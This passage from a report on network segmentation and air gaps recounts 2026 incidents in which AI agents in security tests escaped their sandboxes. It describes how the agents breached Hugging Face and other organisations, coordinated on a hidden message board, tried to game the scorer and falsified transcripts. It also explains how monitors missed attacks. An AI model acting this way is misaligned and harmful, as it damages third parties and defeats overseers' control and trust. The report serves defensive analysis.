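If the worm reached far fewer machines in condition 3 than in condition 1, segmentation would have helped even with shared passwords. If the number fell only in condition 4, organisations would need to separate their accounts before they could expect much from new firewalls. The size of any fall in condition 2 would show how much organisations could gain without dividing the network.

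The zoned networks would have to keep the connections that the imaginary company needs for its work, including those for updates, backups and central management. If the researchers removed every connection between zones, the worm could not cross, and they would learn nothing from the test. They should also simulate staff and customers using the systems, because otherwise a design that made every server unreachable would get a perfect score.

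The researchers should change which zone each machine is in from run to run, because one arrangement might happen to put all the GPUs behind a barrier. They should record how many machines the worm reached, how long it took, and whether it reached an important one such as the backup server. Counting its failed attempts would show how many chances a defender had to notice it. Some runs should last longer than a week, because in a shorter run a barrier that only delays the worm may appear to have stopped it.

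In the original study, the number of machines reached varied by about three from run to run. If the new runs vary as much, 15 runs per condition should be enough to detect an average difference of three or four machines. Zoned runs could vary more, because the worm might take most of the network or very little of it, depending on whether it found a way across zones. The researchers would then need more runs.

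Researchers should repeat the comparison with a stronger model, because a barrier that stops the 2025 model may have little effect on a newer one. Guan and colleagues ran their 15 week-long tests simultaneously on 30 GPUs, so the same equipment could run the four basic conditions in about four weeks.

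## AI agents that left their test networks in 2026

During 2026, AI agents in several security tests got onto the Internet and attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. In these tests, a model must break into a practice target, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Before releasing a model, developers use the results to judge how dangerous it could be. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because the model might otherwise refuse the task. Everyone else's safety then depends heavily on the isolation of the test network.

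### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym in sandboxes with no direct Internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an Artifactory package server inside its research network. That server could fetch files from outside the network.

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents escaped through the package server. On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the Internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting the package server. Other agents had reached the Internet through the same server the day before.

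The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set. The agents used exposed credentials like these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together).

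Hugging Face's internal connections helped the agents spread. The agents collected credentials from servers in four cloud regions. Separating the regions gave no protection because the same flawed software ran in all of them. One stolen credential let the agents into a tool that managed access to clusters and listed about 54 destinations. Stolen VPN credentials let them join the company's private network and get past the network barriers around its source code.

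Some barriers held. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials, but they covered only that server, and the system refused its requests for wider access. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, but Modal said its platform and the isolation between its customers remained intact.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

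OpenAI made the connection because agents had already attacked its own research network. On 19 July they took control of a cluster there and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers that could have exposed part of the internal network to the Internet. The agents read the secrets after the first alert, at 12:03 UTC, and before staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

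### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put it. The technical report gives the sequence:

1. By 26 May, agents had reached the Internet through the package server. An internal team noticed some forbidden Internet access at about the same time.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages on the package server, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
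3. On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had given themselves administrator access.
4. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its security tests on 7 July.
5. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the Internet again. The rebuilt server had been online for less than two days.

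The rebuild kept a complex server that agents could contact and that had access to the Internet. It also could not undo what the main model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the earlier messages and Internet route were available, and agents running it soon found new versions of both. Restoring machines from clean copies, the normal way to recover from a break-in, may not be enough when the intruder is a model that was trained on the compromised network.

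OpenAI believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but it is easier to say now that the details of the attack are known. Staff had received alerts in June and early July, so the company needed people ready to stop a test as well as better detection.

### The shared message board

OpenAI meant to separate the agents from each other as well as from the Internet. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, sent a small team to examine how that separation failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

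Each agent had its own sandbox, but all of them could use the same package server, which did not keep its users' activity separate. In May and June, the agents left messages there using a credential that OpenAI gave to all of them. OpenAI removed this credential from new work when it rebuilt the server, but the agents then found that they could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install software. Separate credentials would therefore not have been enough to isolate the agents, because they would still have shared the server.

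This was a failure of compartmentalisation, and it made a single discovery much more useful. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If any does, a message board lets all 1,200 use the flaw, whereas usually only one or two could if the agents were unable to communicate.

The agents shared discoveries this way. The one that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials posted them on the board, and agents in separate tests repeated each other's break-in methods. METR found that the group reached goals no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One agent became a coordinator and sent others hundreds of assignments.

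The board also passed information between models. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server and used it to regain administrator access. An organisation that runs agents one after another on the same equipment may need to erase what each leaves behind.

Flaws in the test gave the agents a reason to look for help. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers online. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

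METR's review is the best outside check on these events, but the team spent only six days at OpenAI, did not try to confirm OpenAI's own report, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

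### Internet connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no Internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

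In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database of customer data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude then used that company's credentials to continue the attack. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

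In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July about the previously disclosed incidents had not noticed the break-ins either.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found a similar rate, six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, a developer with that rate would have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs and a 99 per cent chance in 100,000. A small trial can therefore miss a failure that is almost certain to occur in a full testing programme.

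Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the attacks. They usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. Customers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours, which left little time for careful review.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same real website, whose name its engineers had accidentally given to a fictional company.

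This was a common-mode failure, because one supplier's mistake affected several competing developers that run separate networks. Sharing a supplier also made the repair easier, since Irregular could disable the faulty test for every customer at once.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude seemed to treat everything it encountered as part of a simulation. Its later assessment is less favourable. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

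The false statement about Internet access may have made the open connection more dangerous, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. But Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This strongly supports isolation, which would have worked even though the models behaved badly.

### The UK tests with deliberate Internet access

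The UK's AISI gave its agents Internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges. AISI found that agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of them. AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

The tests covered seven models on two cyber ranges, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal when the network is open.

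AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the tests lasted for several days, and some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for much of that time.

About one in 12 of AISI's runs led to an unauthorised action, a far higher rate than Irregular's. The two figures come from different tests and models, so comparing them does not establish how much difference an open connection makes. AISI's result does show that unrestricted Internet access can be unsafe even when a test needs some access. Egress control could have limited the agent to the few destinations the test required, although the agent might still have misused those.

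### Types of boundary failure

| Boundary | Case | What the agents reached | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | 41 servers and four private code repositories | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July |
| Defeated | OpenAI's research network, 19 July | Control of a cluster and 956 secrets | OpenAI, the same day |
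| Absent | Separation between OpenAI's agents on the package server, May to July | A message board that about 1,200 agents used in July | An OpenAI team in late May, though incident leaders did not know its significance in early July |
| Misconfigured | Anthropic's four incidents, from January | Data and credentials at several organisations, and 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Anthropic, up to about seven months later |
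| Misconfigured | Meta's and OpenAI's models at Irregular | Outside organisations | Public by early August |
| Open by design | AISI, 25 to 28 July | Real people and organisations, but no successful attack | AISI, which contained it about an hour after discovery |

Claude could reach the Internet in the Irregular incidents because a misconfigured boundary left no working barrier in its way. The incidents are evidence of how networks are isolated in practice, but they cannot show whether a properly sealed network would have contained Claude.

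The protection an organisation gets from isolation still depends on how carefully staff apply it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test environments, staff accidentally leave 5 per cent of them open, and agents can escape from 1 per cent of the sealed ones. About 60 environments are then unsafe. A perfect sandbox would reduce that to 50, while a simple check that catches nine out of ten mistakes would reduce it to about 15, even with the original sandbox. Anthropic had evidence that such mistakes were common. Its later review found various other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

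The escape from OpenAI's network is better evidence about the limits of isolation, because agents got past barriers that were in place. But the network was never air-gapped. OpenAI's direct controls on outgoing traffic worked when an agent tested them on 9 July, but the weakness was a permitted connection to a server that had its own route to the Internet.

Guan and colleagues' worm experiment used a safer arrangement, in which the local server stored only copies of software. The barriers held, but the model they contained was much weaker than OpenAI's. A stronger agent that took over such a server would still have had at least one more barrier to cross.

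### Undetected cases and missing safeguards

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report, so the companies in the table are not necessarily the worst offenders. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, also names Google among the companies whose models hacked real organisations. Johnson adds that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Their figure is a guess, but the known cases give some support to the idea that many escapes went unnoticed.

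US Rep. Casar's office made the same complaint in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. The office noted that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its systems would have caught the incidents. The letter cited a delay of about three months, but with the January case, the longest delay is now more than twice that.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

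Agents may also interfere with the records that investigators rely on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Investigators can be more confident in logs that the agent cannot write to.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and these investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its staff and records for an initial eight weeks.

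The missing safeguards make it hard to apply these results to ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software customers normally get could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Both companies were testing their own products, but it is reasonable to expect customers' agents to escape less often. The results without safeguards are more relevant to developers' internal research and to anyone who obtains a model's weights and can therefore remove its safeguards.

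### Pauses and rebuilt test networks

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym by 20 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Four days later, it found and shut down another version of the same model family that had been running unnoticed. Guan and colleagues had also overlooked a copy when they tried to stop their worm, so an accurate list of running models may matter as much as the ability to switch them off.

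Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that both companies also paused some of their training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models and suspended outside security tests of those models.

OpenAI removed the package server from the environment where the agents had run. It now runs high-risk work in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It also added controls to stop programs from changing their own network boundaries. Some high-risk work can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, so an agent still has one permitted connection to attack.

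Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to allow only one connection by default, to the model itself, and to check this before every evaluation. It also asks them to first let the model try to escape while people watch closely, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to tell the model not to use the Internet rather than tell it that there is no Internet access.

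These changes address the faults that the companies found. There is no independent evidence yet of how well the new networks would contain a stronger model, and OpenAI's rebuild in early July suggests that fixing known faults may not be enough.

### The October 2026 federal guidance

In October 2026, three US government bodies published voluntary guidance on securing AI tests: CISA, the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. US agencies now prefer to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, and the guidance uses it for the same kinds of models and agents that escaped during the summer.

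According to Johnson, the guidance is the federal government's most detailed advice on sandboxes for AI tests. It recommends technical controls on the test environment and separate monitoring to make sure that models do not use tools or privileges they should not have. It also advises security teams to examine the software around the model, the host machine and the wider network, because each can stop or detect unauthorised Internet access. The teams are also advised to search for unauthorised communication and anything an agent has left behind to regain access later.

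The guidance warns developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies were doing almost exactly that, because the records are too large for people to read. Anthropic's test of a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident supports the warning. The monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A network control avoids this weakness if it blocks connections regardless of what the model writes.

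Companies should also bring in independent auditors and decide in advance when to shut down a test or a model. Under the guidance, staff should brief senior executives on the risks, and the executives should then help decide whether to pause or restart work. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised in June that a run could continue. The company restarted its tests in July, before its incident response leaders understood that the agents were working together.

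## Field evidence on segmentation and air gaps against human-directed attacks

People have been breaking into segmented and air-gapped networks for decades, while AI agents have been escaping test networks only since 2026. The record of human attacks is biased toward failures, because investigators report breaches in detail but seldom hear about barriers that held.

### Two worms in 2017

The WannaCry worm reached Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on 12 May 2017. The main public account is the National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). According to HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, a summary for health service accountants, the worm affected 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, mostly family doctors' surgeries. The NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

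Digital Health reported that only 37 of the 81 trusts were locked out of infected devices, which included MRI scanners and blood-testing equipment. The attack disrupted the other 44 less directly. Some trusts disconnected from NHS email and from N3, the broadband network that joined NHS sites, according to a summary published by NIK, Poland's state audit office. This precaution made the response harder to coordinate, and officials had to telephone hospital chief executives.

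The worm spread through the Internet and N3, and every infected organisation had Windows computers that lacked a patch or were too old to receive one. The auditors, quoted in Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7*, concluded that managing Internet-facing firewalls would have protected even organisations that had not patched. That may be too optimistic for a hospital that filtered traffic from the Internet but not from N3.

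Blocking traffic could also do harm. WannaCry tried to reach a web address before locking files and stopped if it succeeded. A researcher registered the address, which saved many infected computers, but those that could not reach it still lost their files.

NotPetya followed in June, hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry but also collected passwords from each computer's memory, so it could take over patched machines too. The Danish shipping company Maersk kept control of its ships but lost its booking, cargo-information and terminal-gate systems. BTW Media reports that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

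Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that decide who may sign in, each kept a copy of the account directory so that any of them could restore the others. Bekker (2018) recounts that nobody had planned for losing them all at once. After calling offices around the world, staff found one surviving controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Maersk's former security chief instead places it in Lagos, Nigeria. BTW Media cautions that the Ghana story, best known from WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), is journalism and not an official forensic report. In both versions, an accidental disconnection saved the directory.

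Having a variety of systems also helped. NotPetya attacked Windows, so Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and storage network were unaffected, and its backups survived. But the index to those backups was on an infected server.

A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping one copy of its directory offline. If staff refresh the copy every Sunday and an attack comes on a Friday, the company loses five days of account changes. Redoing those is much less work than rebuilding the directory from nothing.

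### Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also tried to wipe computers at a plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the FBI links to Russia's security service.

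Each farm had one device that served as its firewall and let staff connect remotely. Its sign-in page was open to the Internet and required only a password. Many farms had divided their networks into zones, but the attackers had administrator control of the device that enforced them. They probably used that control to obtain an account with access to every zone, and they could have rewritten the rules if no such account had existed.

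Many controllers behind the firewall still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some and deleted files from others. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but continued to generate electricity. According to CERT Polska, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

One form of separation probably did help. Polish grid operators usually require farms to communicate with the operators' control systems over a serial link, a simple connection that carries only a narrow set of industrial messages. CERT Polska thinks this makes it harder to attack an operator directly from a farm, and it reports damage at the farms but none to the operators' control systems.

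The attackers found another way to use a grid operator's equipment. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* took more than three months to reconstruct how they reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people:

1. They entered a wind farm through its firewall and signed in to a mobile router there.
2. The router's SIM card gave access to a private mobile network that the grid operator ran for equipment at many sites. The attackers began scanning this network on 18 December.
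3. They found one of the heating plant's controllers on it, still using its factory password.
4. Through that controller they entered the plant's industrial network, which they explored for a week.
5. On 29 December they stopped several other controllers and set new passwords on them, which shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system.

The wind farm had followed the rule about serial links, but its router also had an ordinary network connection to the rest of the farm, which the rule did not cover. The private mobile network let any device contact any other. CERT Polska found that this setting is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It now advises plants to trust such a network no more than the Internet.

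On two days, the attackers tried to guess passwords for the heating plant's own firewall and failed, but by then they were already inside the network it protected. Staff recovered by resetting the controllers and reloading backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Barriers between machines did little to stop the attack at the larger plant, because the attackers had stolen accounts with authority over the whole Windows network. They used the network's normal administrative tools to send out a program that destroys files. Security software on the machines stopped the program on more than 100 computers where it had already started.

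The attackers also tried stolen passwords on the victims' Microsoft 365 accounts. When a password worked, the attackers downloaded email and files about industrial control systems and plans to modernise them. So even if a company isolates its plant, an intruder can study the plant before the attack using descriptions the company stores in the cloud.

### US water systems

In July 2026 attackers took over pump and valve controllers at water utilities in at least 12 US states. According to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, CISA counted more than 100 affected water systems, and the attackers typically entered through a controller connected directly to a mobile modem. They changed the controllers' network addresses and set passwords that locked the operators out.

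A group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, and the US government has tentatively blamed Iran. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the methods as basic and the defences as extremely weak, with default passwords or none at all. In April, US agencies had warned the sector about Iranian-affiliated attacks, according to a notice from the US environmental regulator (EPA, 2026).

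A firewall between a utility's offices and its pumps would not have stopped the attackers, because they ignored the office computers and went directly to the controllers (American University, *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*). The missing barrier was between the controllers and the Internet. With a secure gateway there, an attacker would first have had to steal a password, break into the gateway or take over an operator's workstation (Fortune, 2026).

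Contractors had set up similar equipment in much the same way for several utilities, which may have let the attackers repeat one successful attack many times even though the utilities did not share a cloud platform or a network.

The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists both flooding and loss of pressure as effects, and loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Some utilities told residents to boil their water. CSIS therefore gives manual operation and reserve water too much credit when it says they prevented severe effects such as flooding or contamination.

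Where staff could disconnect quickly, the harm was small. In Braham, Minnesota, workers noticed a faulty well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The town's water tower usually holds enough water for two days, so nobody lost service. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, took two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations off the mobile network and ran them by hand, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

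Running by hand all the time would be expensive. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, would need more than twice its staff to work offline, according to its superintendent in New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026). This helps explain why the connections persist. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* cites a security company's study that found 791 controllers of one of the attacked models still reachable from the Internet on 17 November.

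The FBI and EPA suggest that utilities consider private mobile networks for their modems. Such a network would have hidden the controllers from the July attackers, but the intruders reached the Polish heating plant through the same kind of network. Utilities that adopt one need to make sure it stops devices from contacting each other.

### Why successful barriers leave few records

An attack that fails at a barrier may leave only a few rejected sign-ins in a log that nobody reads. Even if staff notice, they have little to gain from publishing the details, which could help the next attacker.

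Small disruptions can also look like ordinary faults. The Polish heating plant was undergoing maintenance when its turbine stopped, and its managers assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. By then much of the evidence was gone, partly because the attackers had wrecked the controller they came in through and resetting the other controllers had erased the logs on them. John Boisvert, who runs a New Hampshire water company, told New Hampshire Bulletin that there had probably been more attacks on water systems than anyone knew.

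Public records therefore cannot show what share of attacks segmentation stops, but they do include some partial successes. At several Polish farms, the attackers failed to guess the administrator's password on the operators' display computer, and the computer survived. Some organisations that had installed SolarWinds' compromised software escaped further intrusion because their firewalls blocked its outgoing connections.

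The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack shows that segmentation can keep attackers out of control systems without preventing a shutdown. Criminals encrypted computers on the company's business network, and investigators found no sign that they had reached the systems that control the pipeline. The company still shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days because it could not be sure at first how far the attack had spread. Segmentation would have helped Colonial more if staff could have quickly confirmed that it was working.

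### Malware that crosses air gaps

In 2008 someone put an infected USB drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. The malicious program on it spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The Pentagon banned USB drives for a time and took about 14 months to clean its networks. The public still doesn't know whether the program sent any secrets out of the classified systems.

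Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap to do physical damage. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, most likely on a contractor's USB drive. There it searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Analysts believe it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet could do this without live instructions because its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, already knew in detail how the plant worked.

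The security company ESET reviewed 17 families of malware built for air-gapped networks. SecurityWeek reported that they had appeared over 15 years, including four in 2020. All 17 used USB drives and attacked Windows. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or files that Windows opens automatically when someone inserts a drive, according to ESET's site, WeLiveSecurity (2021).

Some of these families let an attacker work remotely. The malware infects an Internet-connected computer and hides commands on a USB drive that someone plugs into it. The isolated machine runs those commands when the drive is plugged in, and any stolen files travel back the same way. Other families have no Internet-connected component, so a person near the target has to carry the drive.

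ESET's review *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) covers only malware with a covert offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker, so it leaves out programs that arrive in an infected update and never report back. It also cannot show how often air gaps prevent attacks, because it includes only malware that was built and later discovered. It does suggest making strict control of USB drives a priority, since this would have obstructed every malware family in the review.

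Researchers have shown in laboratories that an infected computer can leak data through physical signals, typically at rates between one and a few thousand bits a second and over a few metres to a few tens of metres. At 1,000 bits a second, sending a short password would take less than a second, and sending a one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years. ESET found no real case in which attackers used such signals or were suspected of using them.

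### Claimed and real isolation

Many supposedly isolated networks have connections that their owners have forgotten or never knew about. In May 2011, Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that his department had never found an industrial control network fully separate from the company's business network in hundreds of assessments of private companies (*Cybersecurity*, 2011). On average, he said, it found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

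If each of 11 connections had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a weakness an intruder could use, the chance of at least one way through would be about 43 per cent. The real chance could be much lower, because some of the connections McGurk's teams counted may have had good firewalls. The companies were not a random sample, and the count is 15 years old.

Recent assessments suggest that the problem persists. In July 2025 CISA and the US Coast Guard described a search for intruders at a large infrastructure operator. They found none, but ordinary user accounts on the office network could reach the zone containing the industrial control systems. Many workstations also shared administrator passwords, which staff had stored in readable files.

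A year later, during the attacks on water utilities, CISA (2026) warned that even organisations with mature security should check their external connections. Operators, suppliers and contractors had installed mobile modems that were not listed in any inventory. Routine scans missed these modems because a company usually scans the Internet addresses it knows it owns, and a contractor's modem uses an address that belongs to a telephone company.

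A network diagram is therefore weak evidence of an air gap. To confirm one, staff have to walk through the site looking for modems, try to open connections from both sides of the supposed gap, and repeat these checks after each contractor's visit. The same kind of unchecked assumption let Anthropic's models reach real organisations in 2026.

### The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed details of the hacking campaign it had detected in September and linked to a Chinese state group, which it calls GTG-1002. The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as authorised security testing and dividing it into small tasks that looked harmless separately.

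Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning to attack. Claude then looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and tried them on other internal systems. It worked out on its own which accounts could access which databases. The group succeeded against a small number of its targets.

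Anthropic did not name the victims or describe their networks, so we cannot tell whether segmentation explains why a few attacks succeeded and many failed. It could have mattered, because Claude spread mainly by reusing stolen passwords. Separate credentials for each system would have made each stolen password less useful, and firewalls between zones would have limited how many systems Claude could try it on.

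The model's mistakes also slowed the group down. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and operators had to check its results. Some outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces that other defenders could look for. Anthropic is also the only source for the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

Claude ran on Anthropic's servers throughout, so every step inside a victim's network depended on an outside connection that an air gap would have cut.

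### An AI attacker behind an air gap

Most intruders need to see the result of one step before they choose the next. Behind an air gap, they get those results only as fast as people carry drives across it. The AI worm built by Guan and colleagues needed hundreds of calls to its model for each machine it attacked. If each call had to reach a model outside the air gap on a drive that made one round trip every working day, 300 calls would take more than a year.

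A model running inside the isolated network would remove that delay. It could study the machines it found, choose a target and change its plan after a failure. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant before they released it, but a capable model might be able to gather that knowledge once inside.

The Polish attack suggests what this flexibility could change. The attackers' automated tools damaged devices in order of network address, and when they failed on one device, they skipped the rest in that part of the network. At the heating plant, the attackers could not connect to some motor controllers because they tried the wrong port. An AI agent might well have noticed and corrected the error, so some equipment survived because of a weakness that a better attacker would not have.

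AI is already making such attacks easier to prepare. A security executive told SC Media that five US agencies had warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to write working scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, the same family of controllers that intruders stopped at the Polish heating plant. Attackers who use AI this way still connect from outside, so isolation remains effective against them.

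An independent AI intruder also needs storage and computing power. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte. A model that fits on one high-end graphics processor might take up 40 gigabytes, or 80,000 times as much. That would fit on a cheap USB drive, but copying it would take minutes and leave a noticeably large file. Pump controllers cannot run such a model. An office computer might run a smaller or slower one, but the constant heavy load could reveal it.

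How much protection remains also depends on what the attacker wants. A spy has to get the stolen files out, and a criminal demanding a ransom usually has to show that payment will bring the files back. An air gap obstructs both, however capable the attacker's program is. Sabotage does not require communication with the attacker, and the program that attackers used to erase files in Poland had no way to contact them. However, attackers who release such an autonomous program cannot call it off, correct it or learn whether it worked.

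Organisations, including the US military, are now putting graphics processors and AI models inside isolated networks for their own use. An intruder could use those processors instead of bringing its own computing power. If the organisation's own model misbehaves, it is already inside the network and may have permission to use the systems around it. The air gap then protects everyone outside but does much less for the machines inside, which depend on internal zones and separate credentials, including rules about which machines may contact the model.

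## Surveys, exercises and official plans for disconnection

### How widely organisations use segmentation

Most surveys on segmentation come from companies that sell it. Akamai, which sells microsegmentation software, surveyed 1,200 security and technology leaders for a study published in 2025. About 90 per cent said their organisations used some form of segmentation, but only 35 per cent had adopted microsegmentation. They most often cited network complexity as the obstacle.

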